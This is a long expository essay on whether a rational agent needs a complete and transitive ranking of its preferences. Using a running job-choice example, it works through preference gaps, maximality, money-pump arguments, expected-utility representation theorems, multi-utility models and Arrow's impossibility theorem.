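# Does a rational agent need a consistent ranking of its conflicting preferences?

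## Wants, preferences, rankings and utility

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options, given what it wants and believes. Its standard model is an agent that can rank all its options consistently, from most to least preferred. People often want things they cannot have together, and someone whose wants conflict in this way may not have such a ranking. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether rationality requires one.

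Suppose Nadia has two job offers. A consultancy would pay her $90,000 a year for work she finds dull, and she would be home for dinner on two workdays a week. A museum would pay her $60,000 for work she finds absorbing, and she would be home for dinner on four. The two jobs are her options. Her wants are the things she cares about in an option, namely money, interesting work and time with her family. Wanting money is not in itself a preference, because a preference is comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective evaluation of one item relative to another, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y".

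Ordinary speech does not clearly separate wants from preferences over options. Someone who prefers pink to grey likes a property that many situations could have, whereas someone who prefers a pink living room to a grey one is comparing two particular states of affairs. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* uses this example to explain the philosopher Philip Pettit's point that we desire both properties and states of affairs, and that the properties we see in a prospect determine how much we prefer it.

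### Ranking wants and ranking options

A friend tells Nadia to get her priorities in order. The friend could mean that she should rank her wants, weight them, or rank the jobs.

Suppose she ranks family first, then interest, then money. This priority ordering does not by itself determine which job she should choose, because it does not specify how much money should count against how much family time. She could give the ordering lexical priority, so that a lower want counts only when the higher wants are tied. The museum job then wins because it offers more family time. It would still win if it offered only one extra family dinner a year and the consultancy paid ten times as much, so few people would accept lexical priority among everyday wants once they saw this implication.

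Weights, by contrast, are rates of exchange between wants. Suppose Nadia scores the interest of each job out of ten and gives the museum three points more than the consultancy. If an extra evening a week is worth $6,000 a year to her and a point of interest $5,000, the museum's advantages come to $27,000. That is less than the $30,000 she would lose in salary, so she should take the consultancy. If an evening is worth $8,000, the advantages come to $31,000 and she should take the museum. The better choice changes even though she ranks an evening above a point of interest in both cases.

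Adding up in this way also assumes that the worth of an evening at home does not depend on how dull the day was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this kind of independence among the method's strong assumptions. The weights also may not exist before the decision. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that a person assigns weights while deciding: "The process not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them."

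Nadia can rank the jobs without doing any of this. If the museum matched the consultancy's salary, it would be at least as good in every respect, and she could prefer it with no view about which want matters most. She might also prefer the museum at its actual salary of $60,000 to the consultancy at its actual $90,000, but prefer the consultancy if it paid $150,000. That ranking is consistent, but neither "money first" nor "family and interest first" describes it. An observer could infer that the museum's evenings and interest are together worth between $30,000 and $90,000 to her. Many sets of weights fit that range, and she need not have any of them in mind.

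Requiring a consistent ranking of options is therefore different from requiring a ranking of wants. Still, many authors hold that people form preferences between whole options by aggregating their preferences about single aspects. Others hold that people construct an overall preference when asked for it, and often talk about aspects only to rationalise that preference afterwards.

### Strict preference, indifference and gaps

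Theorists usually start from one relation, "at least as preferred as", and use it to define the others. For any two options X and Y, there are four possibilities.

| X at least as preferred as Y? | Y at least as preferred as X? | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for X |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for Y |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Preference gap |

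Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent. Completeness excludes the last row of the table. Preferences are transitive if, whenever X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, X is at least as preferred as Z. A consistent ranking, in the full sense, is a set of preferences that is both complete and transitive. When there are finitely many options, such a ranking also allows a utility function, which assigns a number to each option and gives the higher number to whichever option the agent prefers.

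Circular preferences are strict preferences that run in a loop. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 who could have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers the full post to the associate post, and the associate post to the assistant post, because each brings more prestige for only a little less money. But he prefers the assistant post to the full one, because it pays a lot more. Each preference has a sensible reason behind it, but prestige decides the first two and money decides the third. Together they violate transitivity, because the first two preferences would require him to like the full post at least as much as the assistant post, and he does not.

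A preference gap departs from the ideal in a different way. Someone with a gap between two options does not rank them against each other, even as equals, but their preferences may still be transitive. A gap is easy to mistake for indifference, since in both cases the agent has no strict preference and might as well toss a coin.

We can tell them apart by sweetening or souring an option, which means making it slightly better or worse in one respect the agent cares about. Suppose someone has no preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If we add a bill to either pot, they will prefer that pot, and if we remove one, they will prefer the other. Now suppose they have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If we add a dollar to the egg, they may still have no preference between the egg and the album, although they would certainly prefer the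 egg with the dollar to the egg without it.

Indifference cannot explain this pattern if the agent's preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent were indifferent between the egg and the album, and also between the album and the egg with a dollar. By transitivity, it would then like the plain egg at least as much as the egg with a dollar, but it prefers the egg with a dollar. So either the agent has a gap in its preferences, or its preferences are not transitive. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes how a person may prefer each improved option to its own plain version, yet have no preference between either improved option and the plain version of its rival. Hare remarks that the person may feel "tortured ambivalence", which people hardly ever feel about two sums of money.

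An observer who sees only choices can run the same test by attaching a small incentive to one option and offering the choice again. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that this method presupposes that the agent values the incentive. A person who notices only differences above a certain size might also fail to respond to a small incentive, even if they assign a definite value to every option. Failing to respond to a dollar is therefore weaker evidence of a gap in their ranking than failing to respond to a range of sums.

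One way to avoid gaps is to define preferences by choices, as economists in the "revealed preference" tradition do. On the simplest version, an option counts as at least as good as another if the agent ever chooses it when the other is available, so an agent that has to choose something from every set of options automatically has complete preferences. But the person with the egg and the album will settle for either object, whether or not a dollar comes with the egg, and will never take the egg without the dollar when the dollar is on offer. Under this definition, the person counts as indifferent between the album and the egg, and between the album and the egg with the dollar, but prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. These preferences are complete but violate transitivity, so having to choose is no evidence that an agent has a consistent ranking.

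Some gaps in a person's ranking exist only because she hasn't finished working out what she prefers. Nadia may not yet know what the museum work is like, and may have a clear preference once she finds out. In *Reason and Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2016) calls this tentative incompleteness and contrasts it with assertive incompleteness, which remains when the reasoning is done. His example is a man named Ashraf who can stop one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh and kill nobody; the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Sen argues that Ashraf may reason as far as he can and conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. This conclusion is not a sign of laziness, and Ashraf can still rank many other pairs. For example, he would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria. The lack of a common unit for cities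 and lives is not enough to explain the gap, since people routinely choose sensibly between bananas and apples, which also lack one. Other philosophical explanations of such cases appeal to incommensurability or parity.

### Choosing without a best option

An agent with gaps in her preferences needs a rule for choosing, but she may be unable to follow the familiar advice to pick the best option. Suppose Nadia has thought hard about the consultancy and the museum, and she neither prefers one job to the other nor is indifferent between them. A call centre then offers her a third job, which is worse than both in every respect. If "best" means at least as preferred as every other option, none of the three jobs is best, so a rule that permits only the best option rules out all three.

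Maximality is the weaker rule that an option may be chosen if no available option is strictly preferred to it. It permits the consultancy and the museum and excludes the call centre. Sen argues that reasoned choice requires nothing more, and illustrates this with Buridan's ass, the donkey in the fable that starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better. Either haystack was better than starving, so the donkey had reason enough to choose one. Such a rule is also needed in practice because, as Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging.

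The stricter rule is sure to yield a choice from every finite set of options only if the agent's preferences are complete and contain no circles. Maximality requires only that they contain no circles. Gaps and circles both violate the ideal of a consistent ranking, but under maximality a gap leaves the agent with more than one permissible option, while a circle can leave it with none. The academic choosing among three posts has no permissible option even under maximality, because for each post there is another he prefers.

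Maximality has a consequence that a full ranking would exclude. Suppose the consultancy adds a second offer, identical to the first but with a $500 signing bonus, and Nadia still ranks neither the improved offer nor the museum job above the other. Before, she could permissibly choose either job. Now she may still choose the museum, but not the consultancy on its original terms. Adding an option has ruled out one of two acceptable options but not the other. This never happens to an agent that chooses the best option from a complete and transitive ranking, because two options that are both best in a small set are tied, so any new option that beats one also beats the other. The pattern looks harmless in Nadia's case, since a better version of the consultancy offer has displaced the original. But people who argue against preference gaps start from the same pattern and try to show that it can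 lead to a sure loss over a series of choices.

### Required, useful or predicted

The claim that a rational agent "needs" a consistent ranking can mean any of three things, and writers often shift between them.

One view is that rationality requires a complete and transitive ranking, so an agent without one is to that extent irrational. Gustafsson defends this view with money pumps, which are series of offers that lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Money-pump arguments belong to a wider family of coherence arguments, which aim to show that an agent whose preferences violate certain conditions will, or can be made to, do worse by its own standards.

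A more modest claim is that a ranking is useful, and it clearly can be. If Nadia had to send a recruiter to negotiate for her, the recruiter could use a complete ranking to decide what to accept in every case. But a person who knows that she prefers one of five objects to all the others doesn't need to rank the remaining four. Even when a ranking is useful, that doesn't show that rationality requires one. Sen argues that it begs the question to say rankings must be complete because completeness helps with decisions, since maximality is already enough for reasoned choice.

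The remaining claim is a prediction that sufficiently capable agents will have consistent rankings. Some writers on artificial intelligence have made it, on the ground that a capable system would not knowingly throw away things it values. This prediction could be true even if rationality doesn't require a consistent ranking, and it could be false even if rationality does. People might fall short of a real requirement all their lives, and a designer might give a machine a complete ranking for convenience even if rationality didn't require one.

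The theorems, arguments and experiments on the subject therefore bear on three questions. Does choosing rationally between conflicting wants require a consistent ranking, or is something weaker enough? Do the coherence arguments establish that requirement, or do they rest on assumptions that an agent with gaps in its ranking could reasonably reject? And can anyone tell a more rational preference from one that is only stronger? Nadia may feel most strongly drawn to the larger salary and still believe that she has most reason to choose the museum. One proposal is to ask what she would prefer after thorough deliberation, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to work out these considered preferences from a person's actual preferences and circumstances.

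## Representation theorems and what they assume

Suppose Nadia has decided that she prefers the museum to the consultancy and the consultancy to the call centre. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 reproduce this ranking, and so do scores of 100, 2 and 1. Either set works if she only has to pick a job, but they give different answers if she has to choose between the consultancy for certain and a coin toss between the other two jobs. If the museum scores 3, the coin toss averages 2, the same as the consultancy, but if the museum scores 100, it averages 50.5.

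A representation theorem gives conditions under which some numerical function orders an agent's options exactly as the agent does. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s. It shows how an agent's preferences between gambles can determine which number to assign to each option.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, which assign a known probability to each possible outcome. We can mix two lotteries by using another chance event, such as a coin toss, to choose which one to play. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives a version of the proof that a computer can check line by line, and states the theorem's four axioms for a finite set of outcomes. Completeness and transitivity mean the same as before, but now apply to lotteries as well as sure outcomes.

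Continuity requires that if an agent prefers lottery P to Q and Q to R, she prefers a mixture of P and R to Q if P is likely enough in it, and prefers Q to the mixture if R is likely enough. Independence requires that if she prefers P to Q, she also prefers a mixture of P and a third lottery to the same mixture with Q in place of P. The thought is that a part the two mixtures share gives her no reason to prefer either one.

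An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms has an expected-utility representation. This is a function that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the probability-weighted average of those numbers ranks gambles exactly as the agent does.

We can work out Nadia's utilities from her choices. We give the museum, her best job, a utility of 1 and the call centre, her worst, a utility of 0. We then offer her either the consultancy for certain or a gamble that yields the museum with some probability and the call centre otherwise. She will take the gamble if the museum is almost certain and the consultancy if the museum is very unlikely. At some probability in between, she is indifferent. If that probability is 70%, the consultancy's utility is 0.7.

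More complicated lotteries reduce to the same form. Suppose a lottery gives Nadia a 50% chance of the consultancy, a 20% chance of the museum and a 30% chance of the call centre. By independence, she can swap the consultancy for the gamble she likes equally well, a 70% chance of the museum and a 30% chance of the call centre. This adds 35 percentage points to her chance of the museum, for a total of 55%. She should therefore prefer the consultancy for certain, since she values it as much as a 70% chance of the museum.

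The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, but the ratios between differences in utility are not. The figure of 0.7 is based on which gambles Nadia would accept, so it reflects both how much she likes the consultancy and how she feels about risk. The ratios therefore do not measure how strongly she feels.

The theorem does not imply that she calculates anything. She might choose on instinct and still have such a representation, provided her choices meet the theorem's conditions. The claim that all behaviour maximises some utility function is a separate one, and it depends on how finely one describes the outcomes.

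The theorem also does not show that she ought to have a consistent ranking, because it takes the ranking as a premise. Conversely, anyone who maximises the expected value of some utility function satisfies all four axioms. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* describes representation theorems as the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility, since they derive the principle from plausible constraints on preference. But someone who rejects completeness will reject the conclusion for the same reason, and the theorem gives her no new reason to change her mind.

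Nothing in the theorem concerns loss or exploitation, so showing that violating an axiom leads to either requires a separate argument for that axiom. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives one for independence. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she now risks getting nothing either way. Her preferences violate independence, since mixing each of the first two options with a one-in-three chance of nothing produces the second two.

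Now suppose she holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of winning, and the prize is an even chance of $3 million. If the ticket wins, a trader will offer her $1 million for the prize, and she knows that she will accept. The ticket therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the same ticket without the trader's offer. So she will pay a small fee beforehand to have the offer removed, though she could get the same result for free by refusing it when it came. This argument assumes that she can't resolve in advance to refuse, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not make this assumption.

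### When the probabilities are not given

Nobody can tell Nadia the exact probability that the museum will close next year. The statistician Leonard Savage handled such cases by deriving both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. The agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, the agent behaves as if she had a single probability for each state and a utility for each outcome.

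Savage's derivation requires a rich set of acts and states, as Duarte (2026) notes in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, so the agent's ranking must be very large. Nadia would have to rank even an act that gives her a long career at the museum if the museum closes. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann later simplified the derivation by adding lotteries with known odds, such as spins of a roulette wheel, to the outcomes.

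The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker avoided these strange acts. In their theory the agent ranks propositions, such as "I take the museum job", and an act is a proposition she can make true. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by the probability of each way given that the proposition is true. Their theorem determines probability and utility less tightly than Savage's, because different pairs of probability and utility functions can fit the same preferences. Like Savage's theorem, it assumes a complete and transitive ranking.

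### A complete ranking without expected utilities

A preference ranking can be consistent and still have no expected-utility representation. This can happen when one consideration has lexical priority over another. Suppose Tom puts safety first and considers pay only when two jobs are equally safe. Job X is safe and pays 100, job Y is safe and pays 50, and job Z is unsafe and pays 1,000. He prefers X to Y because it pays more, and Y to Z because it is safe.

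Tom treats gambles the same way. He compares their chances of giving him a safe job, and looks at average pay only if those chances are equal. His ranking of gambles is complete and transitive, because he can compare any two chances and any two averages. It also satisfies independence, because mixing two gambles with the same third one shrinks the differences in safety and pay between them but does not reverse either.

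Continuity, however, fails. It requires Tom to prefer a mixture of X and Z to Y when the chance of Z is small enough. But a mixture with a one-in-a-million chance of Z is slightly less safe than Y, so he prefers Y. He would still prefer Y if the chance were one in a trillion, and he switches to X only when the chance is exactly zero.

No utility function can reproduce this pattern. If X has a utility of 1 and Z a utility of 0, Y must have a utility below 1, because Tom prefers X to it. If Y's utility is 0.999, a mixture with a 0.9999 chance of X has a higher expected utility than Y, although Tom prefers Y. The same conflict arises for any utility below 1, because some mixture has a chance of X greater than that utility. We can represent Tom's ranking only with two numbers compared in order, first the chance of safety and then the average pay.

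A strict priority ordering is therefore different from an expected-utility representation, and Tom has only the ordering. Nadia's preferences can be represented by utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, but these are assigned to whole jobs, so we cannot tell from them whether she puts family ahead of money or interesting work ahead of both.

It is harder to say whether Tom is irrational. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of sudden death for a second candy bar. His argument against such preferences would also apply to Tom. If Tom holds a gamble that will almost certainly give him X but carries a one-in-a-trillion chance of Z, he will trade it for Y, giving up 50 in pay to remove that chance. He will give up the full 50 however small the chance is.

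Gustafsson describes this as "almost a money-pump argument". A trader can collect a fixed sum from Tom at almost no cost, but Tom gets rid of a real chance of the outcome he most wants to avoid, so he is not paying for something he could have kept for free. Gustafsson concedes that the principle Tom violates may be less plausible than a ban on pure exploitation, though he still finds it compelling. He adds that someone who infinitely prefers one outcome to another should pay any finite sum for a tiny improvement in the odds, which seems fanatical.

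Tom could accept that description without contradicting himself. By his own standards he has lost nothing, since pay matters to him only when safety is equal. The charge of fanaticism is a criticism of his values more than a proof that his preferences are incoherent. There is reason to doubt that many people have such preferences, since someone who says that no candy bar is worth any risk of death may still drive to the shop to buy one. Some writers on artificial intelligence have nevertheless proposed giving artificial agents utilities that violate continuity.

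### Dropping completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness themselves. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) quotes them acknowledging that it might be more realistic to include cases where a person can say neither which of two alternatives she prefers nor that they are equally desirable. The paper gives the example of a patient choosing between a treatment expected to give her 20 more years at 70% quality of life and one expected to give her 15 more years at 90%. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, but this may not help a patient who is unsure whether to trade years for quality at that rate.

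*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume completeness. In a passage that Karni and Vierø quote, Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought that all of them were inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but that completeness was also hard to accept as a standard for how people should choose.

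Aumann's approach uses a single function that gives a higher expected utility to whichever gamble the agent prefers, and equal expected utilities to gambles she is indifferent between. But we cannot recover her preferences from the function, because when one gamble has a higher expected utility than another, she may prefer it or she may have a preference gap between them. In a published correction, *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) also reported that one of his original theorems was false as stated. It held for preferences defined by a finite number of linear functions, or under a stronger version of his continuity assumption.

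In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok represent an agent's preferences with a set of utility functions instead of a single one. She likes one gamble at least as much as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. She strictly prefers it if its expected utility is also higher on at least one of them. If one function favours the first gamble and another favours the second, she has a gap, meaning that she likes neither gamble at least as much as the other. If the set contains just one function, the representation is ordinary expected utility. In a 2002 draft with the same title, the theorem requires only transitivity, independence, a slightly strengthened form of continuity, and a technical condition that any finite set of outcomes meets.

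This applies to Nadia before she made up her mind, when she was unsure whether an extra evening at home was worth $6,000 or $8,000 to her. Each figure gives one utility function, and both functions give interesting work the same value as before. The table expresses each job's utility as the salary at which the consultancy would be as good as that job.

| Option | Evening worth $6,000 | Evening worth $8,000 |
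|---|---|---|
| Museum | $87,000 | $91,000 |
| Consultancy | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Consultancy with $500 bonus | $90,500 | $90,500 |

The two functions rank the museum and the consultancy in opposite orders, so Nadia has a gap between them. Because the bonus makes the consultancy better on both functions, she prefers the improved offer to the original. But the museum still ranks above the improved offer if an evening is worth $8,000, so the gap between those two jobs remains. This insensitivity to sweetening distinguishes a gap from indifference.

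The gap in the example can also be measured in dollars. A bonus above $1,000 would make Nadia prefer the consultancy, and a rise of more than $3,000 in the museum's salary would make her prefer the museum. Karni and Vierø propose a similar measure for gambles, the width of the range of sure sums that the agent neither prefers to a gamble nor ranks below it.

Each function combines money, interest and family, so the two functions don't represent two separate wants or two people inside Nadia. Adding a third function that values an evening at $7,000 would change none of her preferences, because its values are the averages of the other two. We therefore can't infer how many things she cares about from the number of functions. An individual function may also lack features of her overall preferences, as Duarte points out in extending the representation to choices with quantum consequences.

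A single function can still provide a completion, a complete ranking that keeps all Nadia's strict preferences and fills her gaps. If she settles on $7,000 an evening, the museum comes to $89,000 and she takes the consultancy, but at $7,800 it comes to $90,600 and she takes the museum. The 2002 draft includes a proof that preferences satisfying the theorem's axioms always have at least one completion that maximises expected utility.

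According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers and decision theorists hold that rationality constrains the judgements an agent makes but does not require her to judge every pair of options. Most decision theorists still follow Jeffrey in requiring that her preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that she could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules. Nadia already meets that requirement. Those who think she must actually fill the gaps need another argument, and some of them offer money pumps.

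### How continuity can bring completeness back

Continuity comes in several forms, and some of them rule out gaps. Suppose the consultancy's bonus is exactly $1,000. The offer ties with the museum if an evening is worth $8,000 and beats it if an evening is worth $6,000, so Nadia prefers the consultancy on Dubra and colleagues' representation. If the bonus is one cent lower, she has a gap again. One common form of continuity requires strict preferences to survive every sufficiently small change, and Nadia's preference for the consultancy does not.

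Karni and Vierø discuss a known result that a ranking of the usual kind must be complete if it satisfies both this condition and another standard form of continuity. A theorist who adopts both as technical conveniences has therefore assumed completeness without stating it. Karni and Vierø add that under a different definition of weak preference, preferences can be continuous in both senses and still be incomplete.

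Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, worked out when a compact set of utility functions can represent an agent's preferences so that strictly preferring an option always means it has a higher expected utility on every function. On that reading, Nadia would not strictly prefer the consultancy if the bonus were exactly $1,000, only if it were higher.

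### Current work on gaps

Theorists now use sets of utility functions to model preferences. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) models both the members of a group and a planner acting for them this way, and each reserves judgement when two of their own utility functions conflict. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) treats the comparisons on which all the functions agree as the preferences a person is confident about, and examines ways of extending them to a complete ranking.

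An agent with several utility functions can rank gambles cautiously. Under each function, she works out the sure sum that would be as good as the gamble, and she then values the gamble at the lowest of these sums. If Nadia applied this rule to her jobs, the museum would count as $87,000 and the consultancy as $90,000, so she would take the consultancy. The rule would give her a complete ranking by favouring the job whose worth she is sure of, but she would know no more than before about what an evening at home is worth to her.

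Similar models apply to people who are unsure of the facts rather than of their tastes. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, compare two ways of using several probability distributions. An agent might judge one prospect at least as good as another only if it does at least as well on every distribution. Her preferences will then be transitive but may be incomplete. Or she might require only that it does at least as well on some distribution, in which case her preferences will be complete but may not be transitive.

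If Nadia applied the looser rule to her utility functions, she would also remove the gaps in her preferences, but they would no longer be transitive. She would count as indifferent between the museum and either version of the consultancy offer, yet still prefer the version with the bonus to the one without it. We saw the same pattern with the egg and the album when we defined preferences by choices.

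Nakamura and Yanagita also study agents who sort their probability distributions into several groups. Such an agent can compare two prospects by testing whether one does at least as well as the other on every distribution in some group, or on some distribution in every group. Her preferences are complete if she accepts a comparison when either test supports it. If she requires both tests to support it, her preferences satisfy a weakened form of transitivity, which prevents her from reversing her ranking of two sure prospects by comparing each with an uncertain one. She can satisfy both conditions by averaging the margins by which a prospect passes or fails the two tests.

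## Impossibility results on combining several wants into one ranking

The representation theorems take an agent's preferences between whole options as given. Nadia has to form hers from several wants, and might hope for a general method. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several people's rankings into one satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions. If we treat each of Nadia's wants as a voter, his theorem seems to apply to her too.

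### Majority rule among wants

Suppose Nadia now has three new offers, from a bank, a newspaper and a school.

| Job | Salary | Interest (out of ten) | Workday evenings at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $90,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Newspaper | $75,000 | 8 | 2 |
| School | $60,000 | 6 | 4 |

Suppose Nadia is choosing between jobs at a bank, a newspaper and a school, and she wants good pay, interesting work and time with her family. She ranks the jobs bank, newspaper, school on pay; newspaper, school, bank on interest; and school, bank, newspaper on family time. If she prefers whichever of two jobs is better on most of these wants, she prefers the bank to the newspaper (on pay and family time), the newspaper to the school (on pay and interest), and the school to the bank (on interest and family time). Her preferences are then circular, although each of the three rankings is consistent.

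The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in voting in 1785. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used it to explain the circular preferences that experimenters had observed in individuals. He argued that we should expect such circles when people base their preferences on many criteria, and that in many economic situations utility theory cannot even approximate people's preferences. This explanation assumes that people compare options by counting how many criteria favour each one. Someone who traded the criteria off against each other at fixed rates would not have circular preferences.

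If Nadia follows the majority, her choice depends on the order in which she compares the jobs. If she compares the bank with the newspaper first and then the winner with the school, she ends up at the school. She ends up at the bank if she starts with the newspaper and the school, and at the newspaper if she starts with the school and the bank. Arrow later defended requiring a transitive ranking because it prevents this dependence on order. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), Charles Plott showed that transitive strict preferences are enough to prevent it, even if indifference is not transitive. So the need to prevent it is not an argument for a full ranking.

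### Arrow's conditions for one person

Arrow's theorem concerns every possible method, not only majority rule. It has five conditions, which we can restate for Nadia.

| Condition | What it requires of Nadia's method |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | It gives an answer however each want ranks the options |
| Social ordering | The answer is always a complete and transitive ranking |
| Weak Pareto | If every want ranks one option strictly above another, so does Nadia |
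| Non-dictatorship | No single want prevails in every case where it strictly favours one option |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Nadia's ranking of two options depends only on how each want ranks those two |

There are 13 ways to rank three options if we allow ties, so with three wants an unrestricted domain contains 2,197 combinations. Arrow included them all because he wanted a method that people could adopt before they knew anyone's preferences. Majority rule satisfies the last three conditions, but for some combinations, including Nadia's, it does not produce a ranking.

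The theorem states that with more than two options, no method satisfies all five conditions. Nadia's three jobs illustrate the main step of one proof. Suppose she always follows pay and interest when they agree. Both favour the newspaper over the school, so she prefers the newspaper. If she ranks the bank above the school, she follows pay against her other two wants. If she does not, then by completeness she likes the school at least as much as the bank, and by transitivity she prefers the newspaper to the bank. She then follows interest against her other two wants.

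Either way, one want prevails over the other two on a pair of jobs. By independence, it must prevail on that pair whenever her wants divide in the same way, and a further argument shows that it must prevail on every other pair too. We also don't need to assume that Nadia follows pay and interest in particular. Weak Pareto requires her to follow all three wants when they agree, and the same reasoning shows that some smaller group of wants, and finally a single want, must always prevail.

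Arrow called a voter with this power a dictator. Other voters' rankings can still matter, but only when the dictator is indifferent. In Nadia's case, the dictator would be a want with lexical priority over all the others. Tom gives safety this priority, since he considers pay only when two jobs are equally safe, and his method satisfies the other four conditions. An agent who knows only the order in which each want ranks her options must therefore give one want lexical priority or give up another condition.

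### Comparing the strengths of wants

Besides the three orderings, Nadia knows, for instance, that the bank pays $30,000 more than the school. Arrow left such information out because he thought nobody could meaningfully compare the strengths of different people's preferences. Sen later extended the framework to include numerical utilities, and found that the impossibility remains unless we can also compare these utilities between people.

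The same problem arises between wants. Suppose Nadia adds up the numbers for each job, with salaries in thousands of dollars. The bank scores 96, the newspaper 85 and the school 70. If she writes the salaries in tens of thousands instead, the newspaper scores 17.5, the school 16 and the bank 15. The change of unit alone moves the bank from first place to last. So she needs rates of exchange between her wants as well as a measure of each one.

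At the rates we used earlier, $6,000 for an evening and $5,000 for a point of interest, the newspaper is worth $127,000, the bank $123,000 and the school $114,000. This method always gives a consistent ranking, and no want has absolute priority. But it requires Nadia to have definite rates, which the theorem does not supply. Whether she could find them by asking how strongly she feels each want is a separate question.

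If a point of interest is worth only $3,000, the totals become $117,000 for the bank, $111,000 for the newspaper and $102,000 for the school. This is also the order of their salaries, but one matching ranking does not make pay a dictator in Arrow's sense. A dictator has to prevail in every possible case, and the newspaper would have come first if the bank's work had scored zero for interest.

Grading jobs on each want requires less than setting exchange rates between wants. Nadia could grade each job on each want as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and rank the jobs by their middle grade. If the newspaper is good for pay, excellent for interest and poor for family, its middle grade is "good". With an odd number of voters, this method satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem did not cover it. But the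 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a similar impossibility result holds if voters may have very different thresholds for the same grade, so "good" pay and "good" family time must meet a common standard. The method also ignores extremes, since the newspaper would keep its middle grade even if its hours were terrible for Nadia's family.

### Leaving gaps where wants disagree

Nadia can avoid comparing strengths if she gives up completeness. She could prefer one job to another only when it is better on some want and worse on none, and leave a preference gap whenever her wants disagree. Her preferences would then be transitive and no want would be a dictator. The proof above would no longer apply, because it depends on the assumption that if she does not rank the bank above the school, she must like the school at least as much.

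Schwartz (1970), in *On the possibility of rational policy evaluation*, interpreted Arrow's problem as applying to individual as well as collective decisions. He blamed the inconsistency on the condition of collective rationality, which requires a ranking.

This solution may leave Nadia's choice largely undecided. Each of her three offers is better than each of the others on some want, so she has no preference between any two of them, and maximality permits her to choose any of the three.

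A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits how much a less cautious rule can help. He kept Arrow's other conditions but required only strict preferences to be transitive. Every method that meets these conditions has a group of voters who prevail whenever they all strictly agree, and each of them can veto a strict preference that goes against their own. Gibbard assumed completeness, but we can apply his result to rankings with gaps by treating the gaps as indifference, which leaves strict preferences unchanged. So if Nadia keeps the other conditions, some group of her wants must work like a committee whose members each have a veto. She can fill more gaps by making the group smaller, but reducing it to a single want would make that want a dictator.

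A single want may also leave some options unranked. Nadia's concern for her family, for example, may not rank a job near her parents against a job near her sister. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, studied agents whose values are incomplete in this way. She showed that under slightly modified versions of Arrow's conditions, the agent must leave unranked any pair of options that the dominant value does not rank. If family were dominant, Nadia would have to leave those two jobs unranked even if one paid far more. If power must be spread somewhat more equally among the values, the agent's preferences cannot even be guaranteed to avoid circles. Binder found that a minimal degree of consistency among the values avoids both results.

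### Letting other options count

Nadia could instead give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. She could then use the Borda count, in which a job gets points for its position under each want, with one point for last place, two for the place above it, and so on. This always produces a complete and transitive ranking of the jobs. The bank, the newspaper and the school each get six points, so she is indifferent between them.

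Now suppose the newspaper also offers her a second post that is slightly worse than the first in every respect and ranks directly below it on each want. With four jobs, the original newspaper post gets nine points, the bank eight, the school seven and the new post six. Nadia would never take the new post, yet adding it makes her prefer the newspaper to the bank. If the bank had offered an inferior second post instead, the bank would have come first with nine points, so an employer could influence her choice by adding an offer she would refuse.

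She could prevent this by scoring a fixed list of all the jobs she can imagine, offered or not. Her ranking would then stay the same when her offers changed, but it would depend on which jobs she had listed. Arrow's condition excludes this method too, since it forbids her ranking of two jobs from depending on how her wants rank a third.

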